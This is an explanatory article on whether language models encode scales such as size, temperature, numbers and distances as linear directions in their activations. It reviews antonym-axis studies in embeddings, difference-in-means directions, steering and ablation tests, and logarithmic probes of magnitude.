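# Directions for size, temperature and other opposite-pole scales in language model activations

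## What it means for size or temperature to be a direction

Language models convert text into long lists of numbers. Text often describes properties that range between two opposite poles, such as small and large, cold and hot, or slow and fast. According to a common proposal, a model represents each of these scales as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. Hot things would lie one way along the temperature direction, cold things the other way, and lukewarm things somewhere between. If this were true, a researcher could find out how hot the tea in a sentence is by measuring where the model's numbers fall along that direction, and could make the model write about hotter tea by shifting the numbers toward the hot end.

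Several arrangements of activations that have little to do with a scale also yield a vector that separates hot from cold, so the proposal is easy to confirm by accident. Most of the work in testing it is telling these arrangements apart.

### Activations, projections and angles

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. A stack of layers then revises each token's vector based on the other tokens (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, master's thesis). A last step turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector computed at one layer for one token. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

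An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is a vector v of length 1. The projection of an activation h onto v is the dot product h · v, a single number that measures the amount of v in h. Braun's two examples of properties with a natural order are size and sentiment. If size had a direction, the projection would be low for tiny things and high for huge ones. He allows that the projection may saturate, so that beyond some value a larger projection no longer means a larger thing.

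Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that models represent concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three claims that earlier work had conflated. For temperature, the subspace claim is that the differences "hot" minus "cold" and "boiling" minus "freezing" are parallel. The measurement claim is that a linear probe, a model that takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, can predict whether the next word will be the hot or cold member of such a pair. The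 intervention claim is that adding a suitable vector to the activation makes the hot word more likely without changing unrelated properties, such as the language of the text.

Park and colleagues treat each concept as an ordered pair, so its direction has a sign, and the vector for cold-to-hot is the vector for hot-to-cold reversed. Their experiments cover 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. One of these is small-to-big, which they built from 20 word pairs such as "brief" and "long". Their main theoretical result is that the three claims coincide under a suitable definition of the dot product. But the proof relies on the formula that converts the last layer's vector into next-word probabilities, and they say they do not address intermediate layers, where much of the experimental work on directions is done.

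Finding a direction for one concept also doesn't show that another concept has one. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are linear, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, while the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that a failed feature was not one of the linear ones. Lee, Canby and colleagues propose that every claim should name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of test inputs. By that standard, a good result for gender in one model's last layer is not evidence about temperature in a middle layer of another model.

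Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello. Researchers first trained linear probes to tell whether a square held a black or a white stone, and these reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose stone was on each square rather than whether it was black or white.

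### What "temperature" might refer to

Temperature invites the same trouble, because at least five different things go by the name.

"Hot" is a pole, one end of the temperature scale. Temperature is an attribute in the terminology of *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026), meaning the property under study, of which hot and cold are contrasting expressions. A model may well have a feature that responds to temperature as a topic and would be equally active for "scalding" and "icy". Being about temperature is a property that a text either has or lacks, so it has no opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes more generally between concepts with a natural contrast, such as male and female, and features without one, such as whether a text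 is about an animal.

The signed scale is different again, because it has to respond to the two poles in opposite ways and to the degrees between them in order. The relation "opposite of" is not a position on any scale, since it links hot to cold but also big to small. A model could complete "the opposite of hot is" using a general component for opposites or components specific to temperature. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a search for both in an antonym task in several languages. The search found tens of neurons for the semantic axis to which a word pair belongs, but no single neuron for the antonym relation in general.

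Finally, a model can encode a numeric value without encoding a pole, since 35 °C is hot for a day in Stockholm, lukewarm for a bath and cold for coffee. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), a preprint, tests eighteen temperatures from -20 to 100 °C and puts the everyday boundary between cold and hot at about 22 °C. It uses a second range, from 35 to 51 °C, as a control because no such boundary falls within it. If the internal representation changed abruptly near 22 °C and smoothly elsewhere, that would suggest it follows the words "hot" and "cold" rather than the number.

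### The difference in means, and three geometries that produce it

The usual way to find a direction is to collect sentences for each pole, average the activations of each group at one layer, and subtract:

v = (mean activation on hot sentences) − (mean activation on cold sentences)

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) apply this formula to valid and invalid arguments, using the activations at the last token before the model's answer. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call this kind of comparison bipolar. In a unipolar comparison, the average on neutral sentences replaces the average on the opposite pole. In their example, comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" is bipolar, while comparing it with "This film lasts two hours" is unipolar.

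A difference in means can separate two groups of sentences even when there is no scale between them. It would separate sentences about bananas from sentences about Tuesdays quite well, for example. A scale from cold to hot is more plausible, but two independent features could produce the same ordering as a scale. Suppose that activations had only two dimensions, and that the average was (3, 0) for hot sentences, (0, 3) for cold sentences and (0, 0) for neutral sentences. The first dimension is then a feature for hot, which is zero for cold sentences, and the second is an independent feature for cold. The difference in means is (3, −3). Projected onto that direction, hot is at about +2.1, cold at about −2.1 and neutral at 0.

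Those three readings are exactly what a single temperature scale would produce, but the model in the example has two unrelated detectors. A sentence about hot tea on a freezing morning might activate both and sit at (3, 3). Its projection would be 0, the same as for a sentence about tax law.

At least three geometries fit the result. Each column in the table below gives made-up coordinates for five words. The difference between hot and cold is (3, −3) in every column.

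| Word | One signed line | Two pole features | A curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (1.5, −1.5) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| warm | (0.75, −0.75) | (1.5, 0) | (2.8, 1.1) |
| lukewarm | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2.1, 2.1) |
| cool | (−0.75, 0.75) | (0, 1.5) | (1.1, 2.8) |
| cold | (−1.5, 1.5) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

The projections in all three columns also put the five words in the right order, so even a perfect ranking from cold to hot does not establish that the scale is a line. The columns differ in where the intermediate words lie relative to the straight path between the poles. On a signed line, they lie on that path. With two pole features, the route from cold to hot runs down one axis to the origin and then out along the other. On a curve, lukewarm lies to one side of the straight path, and no single direction describes the whole scale.

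A model may represent a scale as a curve. Lee and colleagues list studies that found circles for days of the week and months of the year, and spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition. Temperature does not wrap around as the week does, so a full circle would be odd, but an arc would not. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* that a concept such as sentiment takes up several dimensions, because people express it through many words and constructions.

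### Why lukewarm matters

Neutral and intermediate cases distinguish these geometries. The simplest check is to subtract the lukewarm average from each pole's average and compare the two differences. On the table's signed line, they point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. With two pole features, they are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. The curve gives about −0.7, but a curve that bent through a full half circle would also give 0. Telling that curve from two pole features requires the averages for warm and cool, which show whether the path from lukewarm to each pole is straight.

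The choice of neutral baseline also matters. A sentence about tax law is neutral because it doesn't involve temperature, whereas a sentence about lukewarm tea is about temperature but sits at neither pole. Suppose a model has a signed line for temperature and a separate feature for temperature as a topic. With the topic component first and the position on the line second, hot might be (2, 3), cold (2, −3), lukewarm (2, 0) and the tax sentence (0, 0). Measured from lukewarm, hot and cold are exact opposites. Measured from the tax sentence, they share the topic component, so their cosine is only about −0.4. A researcher who used unrelated text as the baseline would wrongly conclude that the line was absent, or at least doubtful.

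The reverse mistake is also possible. In the example with the two detectors, a lukewarm sentence might activate both halfway, at (1.5, 1.5), which lies on the line between hot and cold. The four points, with the tax sentence at the origin, can then be described equally well as a hot feature and a cold feature, or as a topic feature and a signed scale. We cannot tell from the averages which description is right, so a learned dictionary of features may list one line as two entries, one for each pole.

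*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) includes a series of descriptions of water that runs from icy, cold and cool through room-temperature to warm, hot and boiling. It also has sentences about a thermometer with a reading in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and matching sentences in which the display shows no clear value. The matching sentences are about temperature but don't state one, which makes them a better baseline than sentences on an unrelated subject such as tax law. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues likewise wrote two opposing and two neutral sentences for each sentiment topic, so that comparisons within a topic do not pick up its subject matter.

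Cosines also need some caution. Park and colleagues point out that training fixes a model's final-layer vectors only up to a linear transformation. Stretching or skewing the whole space changes the angles between vectors, but the predictions stay the same if the model compensates elsewhere. In their tests, the ordinary dot product gave sensible results for LLaMA-2 but did not capture meaning in the smaller Gemma-2B. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by whether they survive this kind of change. Such changes keep straight lines straight but do not generally preserve angles or lengths. The claim that lukewarm lies on the line between hot and cold is therefore more robust than the claim that the features for hot and cold are perpendicular.

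### Shared across what?

A direction found in one set of sentences is of limited interest unless it also holds elsewhere. "Elsewhere" can mean four things, and a direction that holds in one of these senses may not hold in the others.

The same direction may apply to sentences that differ in form or topic. "The soup is hot", "the soup burnt my tongue" and "the soup is not hot" all bear on the soup's temperature, but a direction fitted on the plain statement may fail on the negation. Something similar happens with truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a preprint on small language models, describes an axis fitted on affirmative statements. It separated true from false on new affirmative statements with a score of 0.981, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but it scored 0.079 on negated statements, getting nearly all of them backwards. A different direction, fitted to both forms,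 scored 0.954 on the negated statements. We would need to test temperature before assuming that it behaves better than truth.

The losses are milder when sentences differ in topic but not in form. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues left out one group of texts at a time, such as the reviews from one domain, fitted a representation on the other groups, and measured how much of the left-out group's contrast it could recover. At the last layer, twenty directions recovered between 14.5 and 56.2 percentage points more than the difference-in-means line alone. Some gain was expected because twenty directions can capture more than one, but the single line did miss part of what separated the poles in the left-out texts.

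If languages share a temperature direction, "hot" minus "cold" should be parallel to "heiß" minus "kalt". Braun illustrates the idea with "man" minus "woman", "Mann" minus "Frau" and "homme" minus "femme". He requires these differences to point the same way, but their lengths can differ.

Another difficulty is that a direction may follow the words or numerals in a text rather than the physical quantity. A large mouse is smaller than a small elephant, but a direction that follows the adjectives will rank the mouse as larger. Similarly, 35 °C and 95 °F are the same temperature, so a direction that puts the second far above the first is following the numerals.

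The most ambitious claim is that scales from different domains share a direction, so that small-to-large and cold-to-hot would be parallel because both run from less to more. Bertolazzi and colleagues found an overlap between two other concepts, the logical validity of an argument and the plausibility of its conclusion. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, two open models from Alibaba, the directions for validity and plausibility had average cosines of 0.53 to 0.64. This similarity could have come from the format, since both tasks ask for one of two labels, so they also compared validity with two other two-label tasks. The cosines were 0.10 to 0.13 for one and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other. Adding the plausibility vector also changed the models' verdicts on validity, and adding the validity vector changed their verdicts on plausibility. A claim that size and temperature share a direction would need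 comparisons of the same kind.

### Readable and used

Even if a probe reads temperature accurately from a model's activations and puts the intermediate words in the right order, the model may not use what the probe reads. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, when a property becomes linearly readable at some layer, from its use, when later computation draws on it to produce the output. Probing alone tests only for formation. Activations hold a lot of information from the input words, and later layers may ignore much of it. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the property, such as the season if most of the hot sentences in its training data were about summer.

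To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the activations while it runs and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of a vector, so h becomes h + βv, where the magnitude of β sets the strength and its sign determines which pole h moves toward. Ablation removes a direction, usually by subtracting h's projection onto it, to find out what the model can no longer do. Patching replaces an activation, or one component of it, with the corresponding part from another run. For example, a researcher might take an activation from "the tea is cold" and insert it while the model processes "the tea is hot".

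These operations test slightly different claims, even when they start from the same vector. Yao and colleagues observe that steering depends on the vector's length and sign, while ablation depends on neither, because removing hot-minus-cold and removing cold-minus-hot are the same operation. In the example with two detectors, ablating the direction of (3, −3) moves both hot and cold to (1.5, 1.5), so the model can no longer tell them apart but can still tell either from a sentence about tax law. Steering from cold to hot doesn't distinguish the two detectors from a real scale, because adding (3, −3) to the cold average gives (3, 0), exactly the hot average, as it would on a real scale. Adding it to the neutral average gives (3, −3), a point with a negative amount of cold, which may correspond to no text.

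The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, Bertolazzi and colleagues could flip nearly all of the model's judgements by steering at late layers, but almost none at early ones. A large vector can also disrupt a model regardless of what the vector encodes, so a changed output is evidence about temperature only when compared with suitable controls, such as random vectors of the same length.

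## Evidence from antonym pairs in word and token embeddings

The oldest method for finding a scale direction predates today's language models and needs only a few pairs of antonyms. Researchers first applied it to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, and later to token embeddings, the vectors a language model starts from. In a language model, they can also move a word along a scale and see the model's answers change.

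### Semantic projection

Programs that build word embeddings track which words occur near each other in billions of words of text, and they give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The distance between two vectors measures only their overall similarity, but people compare things in particular respects. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features from word embeddings* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of dolphins and alligators, which are similar in size but differ in how dangerous they are. The paper's method, semantic projection, recovers both comparisons from the same vectors.

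Here is how it works with invented vectors of three numbers each:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| large | (4, 4, 2) |
| small | (2, 1, 1) |
| huge | (5, 6, 1) |
| tiny | (1, 1, 2) |
| mouse | (1, 0, 4) |
| dog | (2, 1, 5) |
| elephant | (3, 4, 3) |

Large minus small is (2, 3, 1), and huge minus tiny is (4, 5, −1). The two differences agree in the first two coordinates and disagree in the third, so averaging them keeps what they share and cancels the rest. The average is (3, 4, 0). Dividing it by its length, which is 5, gives the unit vector s = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The position of a word w on the size scale is its projection onto s:

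w · s = 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ + 0w₃

This comes to 0.6 for mouse, 2.0 for dog and 5.0 for elephant. These numbers have no units, so they can only be compared with each other.

The last step is to check the ranking against human judgement. Suppose that people rated the three animals 5, 50 and 95 on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between the ratings and the projections would be 0.98, where 1 means a perfect upward straight line and 0 means no linear relationship. A more lenient measure is the share of pairs that have the same order in the ratings and the projections. It is 100% in this example, and guessing would give 50%.

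Grand and colleagues used three words for each end of a scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny", and averaged the nine pairwise differences between their vectors. This average equals the difference between the two groups' mean vectors.

### How well the rankings match human ratings

Grand and colleagues ran their main tests on GloVe, a word embedding with 300 numbers per word. They used nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, cities, US states and first names. They paired these with 17 features, including size, temperature, speed, weight, danger and gender, and kept the 52 combinations that made sense and on which people agreed. Twenty-five people rated the items in each combination.

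The median correlation between projections and ratings was 0.47, and the median share of pairs in the right order was 65%. Disagreement among the raters explains little of the shortfall, since ratings from one half of the raters typically correlated at 0.94 with those from the other half. The correlation between projections and ratings also varied widely, and was 0.94 for first names by gender but slightly negative for cities by cost. Joseph and Morgan (2020) found similar unevenness when they compared word embeddings with surveys of beliefs about kinds of people, with much better agreement on gender than on race.

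The results for physical scales were as follows. Only the first four are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Scale | Category | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Mythological creatures | 0.70 |
| Size | Animals | 0.67 |
| Temperature | US states | 0.57 |
| Temperature | Weather | 0.47 |
| Speed | Animals | 0.36 |
| Size | US states | 0.35 |
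| Size | Cities | 0.14 |
| Weight | Animals | 0.07 |
| Speed | Sports | 0.03 |

The size axis works for animals and dragons but hardly at all for cities, so even within one embedding it doesn't apply to everything that has a size. The poor result for weight is more surprising, because big animals are mostly heavy, and an embedding that ranks animals well by size should also be able to rank them by weight. The problem is probably the weight axis, perhaps because words such as "heavy" and "light" have many other uses.

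Grand and colleagues tested whether a few extreme items had produced the good correlations. Whales often appear near "huge" and mice near "tiny", but the animals in between might be in no particular order. In the 32 combinations that had given significant results, they removed the items with the highest and lowest ratings, two at a time. After they had removed ten items, the median correlation had fallen from 0.61 to 0.47. The raters also agreed less about the remaining items, and the two declines were statistically indistinguishable. The middle of the scale therefore has some order too, though two separate detectors could also produce it.

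They also tried projecting onto only one end of each scale, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", and the median correlation fell to 0.06. One explanation, from *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026), a study of models that process both text and images, is that a component common to almost all words dominates each word's vector. The amount of this component varies between nouns, which can hide their differences in size. Subtracting "small" from "large" removes most of what the two words have in common, so the vector for "large" is not itself a size direction.

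### The same method inside a language model

A language model's embedding matrix is its table of starting vectors for tokens. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) applied the antonym method to the embedding matrices of Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found similar but moderately weaker patterns.

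For human ratings, they used a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, in which an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. They kept 28 scales and the 301 words that the models store as a single token. The scales they discuss include kind–cruel, foolish–wise and bad–good, as well as more physical ones such as soft–hard and fast–slow. They built each axis by averaging the vector differences of ten antonym pairs, after dividing each difference by its length so that pairs whose words lay far apart did not count for more. A word's score was the cosine similarity between its token vector and the axis.

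The correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales, which is respectable for vectors that the model has not yet processed. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* reports that token embeddings in models of the same family often have similar relative orientations. The three Gemma sizes are therefore not independent tests, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the results from Llama and Qwen.

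### Three dimensions of meaning

Kozlowski and colleagues were mainly interested in how the scales relate to one another. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood began asking people to rate words on pairs of opposites, including warm–cold and soft–hard. He found that ratings on different scales were correlated; for example, people who rate something as strong tend to rate it as big. *Bi-dimensional semantic scales* describes an early test with 50 scales, in which two different factor analyses produced the same three underlying factors. Researchers in Osgood's tradition call them evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

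Kozlowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the models using principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scales that account for most of the differences between words. If the 28 scales were unrelated, each component would account for 3.6% of the variation, and three for about 11%. In the Gemma models, the first three accounted for 40 to 55%.

The first component was clearly evaluation, with bad–good contributing most at every model size. The second ran from words like "plain" to words like "spicy", and its main contributors were blank–colorful and bland–savory. Kozlowski and colleagues describe it as closer to "vibrancy" than to potency. The third roughly matched activity. It ran from words like "calm" to words like "rapid", and excited–calm and fast–slow were consistently among its main contributors. The components therefore match human ratings closely for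 evaluation and more loosely for the other two dimensions.

The fast–slow scale shows how loosely the human and model components match. In the human survey, it was one of the two scales that contributed most to the second component, which ran from words such as "lazy" and "soft" to words such as "sword" and "army". In the models, it belonged to the third component. Speed was therefore associated with power in people's judgements but with excitement in the models.

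### Moving a word along one scale shifts it on others

If two axes are not perpendicular, moving a word along one of them also changes its position on the other. Let a and b be unit vectors for two scales and w the vector of a word. Moving the word a distance α along a gives w′ = w + αa. Its projection on b is then

w′ · b = (w + αa) · b = w · b + α(a · b)

For unit vectors a · b is the cosine, so the shift on b is α times the cosine, whichever word we started with.

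Suppose direction a runs from cold to hot, direction b runs from cruel to kind, and their cosine is 0.3. If a word's vector has length 1 and its projection on b is 0.05, moving it 0.35 toward hot along a raises that projection by 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105, to 0.155, so the word also moves toward kind. With a cosine of 0.05, the projection would rise by less than 0.02, and with a cosine of −0.2, the word would move 0.07 toward cruel.

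Kozlowski and colleagues moved each word's vector by this amount, 0.35 times the vector's length, in either direction along each axis. They then rescaled the new vector to the original length, which changes the sum a little. If the example word's vector started with a projection of 0.1 on the hot axis, its length after the move would be about 1.09, and dividing by that lowers its projection on b from 0.155 to 0.142.

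The geometry described so far would hold for any vectors. Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the model's answers follow it. They asked each model whether it associated a word more with one antonym or the other, for example whether "winter" was more kind or cruel, and recorded the probability of each answer. They averaged over ten antonym pairs per scale and both orders of presentation. Then they moved the word's vector along a different scale, such as ugly to beautiful, and asked again.

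The answers changed in proportion to the cosine between the two scales. In the smallest model, the most closely aligned pairs of scales produced average off-target changes of about 10 percentage points. The changes were smaller in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, but the relationship with the cosine was still clear. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because every word's vector was shifted by the same amount relative to its size, and damage should not be greater for aligned scales. The models evidently use the positions of words along these axes, or something closely tied to them.

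A shifted vector may not resemble the vector of any real word. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether the space around each token is relatively flat and smooth, and found that for some tokens it is not. A shift that slightly changes the meaning of one word may therefore affect another less predictably. Kozlowski and colleagues chose the size of their shift after preliminary tests in which the output stayed coherent and the words kept their basic meanings, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

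### What else an axis might follow

An axis made from "large" minus "small" contains every consistent difference between the large words and the small words, which may include word frequency as well as size. If the words for one pole are more common in text than those for the other, the axis will include whatever the embedding encodes about frequency. Dogs might then score higher than capybaras because people write about dogs more often. Grand and colleagues used the most frequent nouns in most of their categories, which narrows the range of frequencies but leaves differences within it. Neither their main analysis nor that of Kozlowski and colleagues includes the obvious control of ranking the items by frequency alone and testing how well that predicts the human ratings.

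General evaluation is a more serious alternative explanation for scales such as kind–cruel. Words differ so much in how good or bad they are that an axis could predict ratings of kindness fairly well by tracking goodness. This could happen even if the kind–cruel and good–bad axes have a low cosine. Many pairs of axes in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.3, only 9% of one axis's squared length lies along the other, but that part can still dominate the ranking of words if they vary much more along good–bad than along the remaining component. One could test this by subtracting the good–bad component from the kind–cruel axis and checking how much of the correlation with human ratings remains.

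Evaluation is a less likely explanation for animals and their sizes, since elephants are not obviously better than mice, but danger or strength might explain the result instead. Grand and colleagues found that a single line for a feature, such as huge minus tiny for size, typically had a cosine of about 0.53 with the average of the feature's other lines, but only about 0.1 with the average for another feature. They conclude that the features are effectively perpendicular. However, these figures are averages over all the features, and an average near zero can include a few closely aligned pairs, or positive and negative cosines that cancel.

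A cosine of 0.53 is an angle of nearly 60 degrees, which is wide for lines meant to represent the same scale, so the choice of antonyms matters a good deal. *Emo-H2A* (2026), which describes a robot face controlled by a language model, reports that the quality of its emotion axes depended more on the number of words per pole than on the language of those words. In a small Qwen2.5 model, axes built from Chinese words had rank correlations of 0.82 with ratings of pleasantness and 0.80 with ratings of arousal.

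A poor result may also come from a badly placed axis rather than from missing information in the embedding. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) combined antonym differences with some human ratings and predicted other ratings markedly better, especially where antonyms alone had done badly. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (2025) improved on this with the data of Grand and colleagues, using axes fitted to reproduce the order of the human ratings. The correlation of 0.07 for the weight of animals is therefore weak evidence that the embedding contains nothing about weight. But an axis fitted to size ratings is somewhat harder to interpret, because it can more easily pick up other properties that correlate with size in those ratings.

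Temperature is particularly difficult because its words have other senses. English speakers call people warm or cold, and "hot" can describe spicy food, gossip or stolen goods. An embedding gives each spelling one vector for all its senses, so subtracting "cold" from "warm" will probably give an axis that runs from unfriendly to friendly as well as from cold to hot. Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, in *The Importance of Context in the Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, found that embeddings failed to account for human judgements of both antonyms and words with several meanings, and they suggest that lack of context is the cause.

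### Are correlated scales a flaw?

Kozlowski and colleagues think at least some of this overlap carries information, because the scales overlap where their meanings do. Researchers often treat the overlap as interference, a side effect of packing many features into a limited space, but random packing would not produce overlap that matches human ratings. Across pairs of scales in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the cosine between the two axes had a correlation of 0.76 with how closely people's ratings on those two scales went together.

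Kozlowski and colleagues also tried to remove the overlap by whitening the space before finding the axes. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space until the tokens are spread equally in every direction. Park, Choe and Veitch had used it to keep unrelated concepts apart. The average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%, which Kozlowski and colleagues take to mean that whitening had discarded part of the meaning.

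This is a good argument against treating every non-zero cosine as an error, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants a direction for temperature alone. If English speakers associate warmth with kindness, an axis can be faithful to English and still measure temperature poorly. The 20% drop is also hard to interpret. People's ratings of kindness are partly ratings of goodness, so an axis with less goodness in it would match them less well even if it were a purer measure of kindness.

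### Before and after context

A token's starting vector is the same in every sentence. It can reflect that elephants are usually big, but it can't distinguish a small elephant from a large one, or record that the tea in a particular sentence has gone cold. Kozlowski and colleagues see an advantage in this, since whatever the embedding matrix encodes can influence everything the model processes. But it also means their results concern what words are typically associated with, not how a model represents the size or temperature of a particular thing.

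In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), two of the same researchers, applied the method to activations from the middle of the model. They gave Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters short prompts, such as a request to define a word, and averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens. They built 32 axes from ten antonym pairs each. The correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8, somewhat higher than in the embeddings, and two Qwen3 models gave similar results. Shifting a word's activations along one axis again changed the models' answers about other scales in line with the cosines between the axes. This effect was far smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, which also responded less on the targeted scale.

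The scales are therefore still present after the model's early processing. But a request to define "elephant" provides almost no context, and the human ratings are still of elephants in general. A test of context would have to keep the noun fixed and vary the sentence, for example by describing a newborn elephant in one sentence and a fully grown elephant in another.

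## Evidence from probes: how models encode numbers, durations and distances

Rankings from antonym pairs have no units, so researchers could check them only against human opinion. Numbers, durations and distances have exact values. An hour is sixty times as long as a minute, for example, so researchers can examine both the order and the spacing of these quantities in a model's activations.

Unlike cold–hot, these scales also have one natural end instead of two opposite poles. Distance, like size, can't go below zero but has no upper limit. Temperatures in Celsius often fall below zero, because the zero point is arbitrary. Much of the research uses logarithms, which are undefined for negative values such as −20, so the results are more directly relevant to size than to temperature.

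In *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) put nouns into sentences such as "The X is heavy" and trained linear probes to predict the object's mass, length or price. The probes chose among twelve ranges, each a fixed multiple of the one before. For length, they were right 43% of the time with ELMo and 42% with BERT, two early language models, and 30% with word2vec, a word embedding. A predictor that ignored the noun would have been right 24% of the time, and noise in the data limited the best possible accuracy to about 57%. The vectors therefore contained some information about the length of objects. Later studies mostly probe numerals directly.

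### Training a probe for log magnitude

The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times you have to double 1 to reach it, so log₂ 8 is 3 and log₂ 1,024 is 10. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 500 and 1,000, because each pair is one doubling apart.

To test whether models encode numbers on such a scale, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, gave open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. They recorded the activation h at the last token of each numeral. They then looked for a vector w and a constant b that brought h · w + b as close as possible to the logarithm of the number x, by minimising

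Σ (log₂ x − h · w − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The sum is the total squared error over all the numerals in the training data. The term λ‖w‖² penalises large weights, which makes the probe less sensitive to chance patterns in those data. If the probe also works on new examples, w is a candidate for a magnitude direction.

Researchers usually score such a probe by its R² on examples not used in training. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that. In the open model Mistral-7B, R² exceeded 0.998 and the typical error was 2.3%, or about 12 for the number 500, so the probe gives a good estimate but rarely the exact number.

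Papers that call number representations "linear" sometimes mean that a direction for magnitude exists, and sometimes that numbers sit at equal intervals along that direction. A linear probe can predict the logarithm of a number, so only the second meaning conflicts with a logarithmic scale.

### Comparing distances between activations

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, uses the whole activation instead of the single direction that a probe finds, and it needs no training. The researcher measures the distance between the activations for every pair of numbers, works out the distances that a theory predicts for the same pairs, and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means that both lists put the pairs in the same order, from closest to furthest apart.

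The linear and logarithmic theories disagree sharply about some pairs:

| Pair | Linear prediction (difference) | Logarithmic prediction (difference in log₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 9 | 3.32 |
| 100 and 110 | 10 | 0.14 |

On a linear scale, 1 and 10 are almost as far apart as 100 and 110. On a logarithmic scale, they are about 24 times as far apart, because 10 is ten times 1 while 110 is only 1.1 times 100. The table also lists how much a probe's output would have to change between the two numbers in each pair if the researcher trained it on raw values or on logarithms.

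A high correlation does not show that a direction exists, because numbers arranged on a curve can produce an equally high one. If the numbers lay along a half circle, spaced by their logarithms, points further apart along the curve would also be further apart in a straight line. The rank correlation with the logarithmic prediction would then be 1. The method tests how the numbers are spaced, regardless of whether the path through them is straight or curved.

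### Logarithmic spacing in three domains

Cacioli's 2026 preprint *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* applied this method to three kinds of quantity. Weber's law, from psychophysics (the study of how physical quantities relate to perception), holds that the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the quantity. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 110 can just tell 1,000 grams from 1,100. A logarithmic scale fits the law because it turns equal ratios into equal distances.

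Cacioli registered the hypotheses before collecting data. The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, both further trained to follow instructions. Cacioli later added an exploratory test of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers alone. The materials were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 (which give 325 pairs), 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Cacioli put each quantity in five carrier sentences, short templates like "The number 50 is a quantity", and averaged the five activations.

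In Llama and Mistral, the rank correlations with the logarithmic prediction ranged from .68 to .96 across the three domains and the 16 layers in the second half of each model. The logarithmic prediction fitted better than the linear one in every case. For numbers in Llama, the correlations at the best layers were .93 to .96, compared with .51 to .69 for the linear prediction. In Qwen, the correlations reached .79 before the last layer, and the logarithmic prediction also fitted better throughout. For durations, however, a curve slightly less compressed than a logarithm fitted best at 9 of the 16 layers in Llama and 4 in Mistral.

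Cacioli controlled for frequency, which the antonym studies did not do, by choosing 26 nouns that matched the numbers in frequency. The distances between these nouns followed their meanings much more closely than their frequencies. The number of digits accounted for 8 to 15% of the variation in the distances between numbers, while log magnitude accounted for 55 to 63%.

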